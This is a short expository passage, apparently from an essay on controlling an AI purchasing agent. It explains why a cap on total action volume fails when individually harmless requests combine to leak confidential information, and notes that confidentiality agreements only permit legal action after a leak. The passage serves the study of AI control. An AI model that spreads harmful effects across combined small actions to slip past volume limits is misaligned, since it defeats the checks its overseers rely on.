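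A limit on total volume doesn't require anyone to foresee the dangerous combination. If each action does harm of at most δ and the harms add up, n actions do harm of at most nδ. Spending works this way, so a cap on the total is effective. In the office example, though, the harms don't just add up, because the first two requests reveal little on their own but reveal much more when combined with the third. A limit of two requests a day would only delay the leak until the next day, and a limit of two requests in total would make the agent useless for purchasing.

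The company could ask the suppliers and the platform to sign confidentiality agreements. It would then depend on them to keep the information private, and if they didn't, it could go to court only after the competitor had found out.
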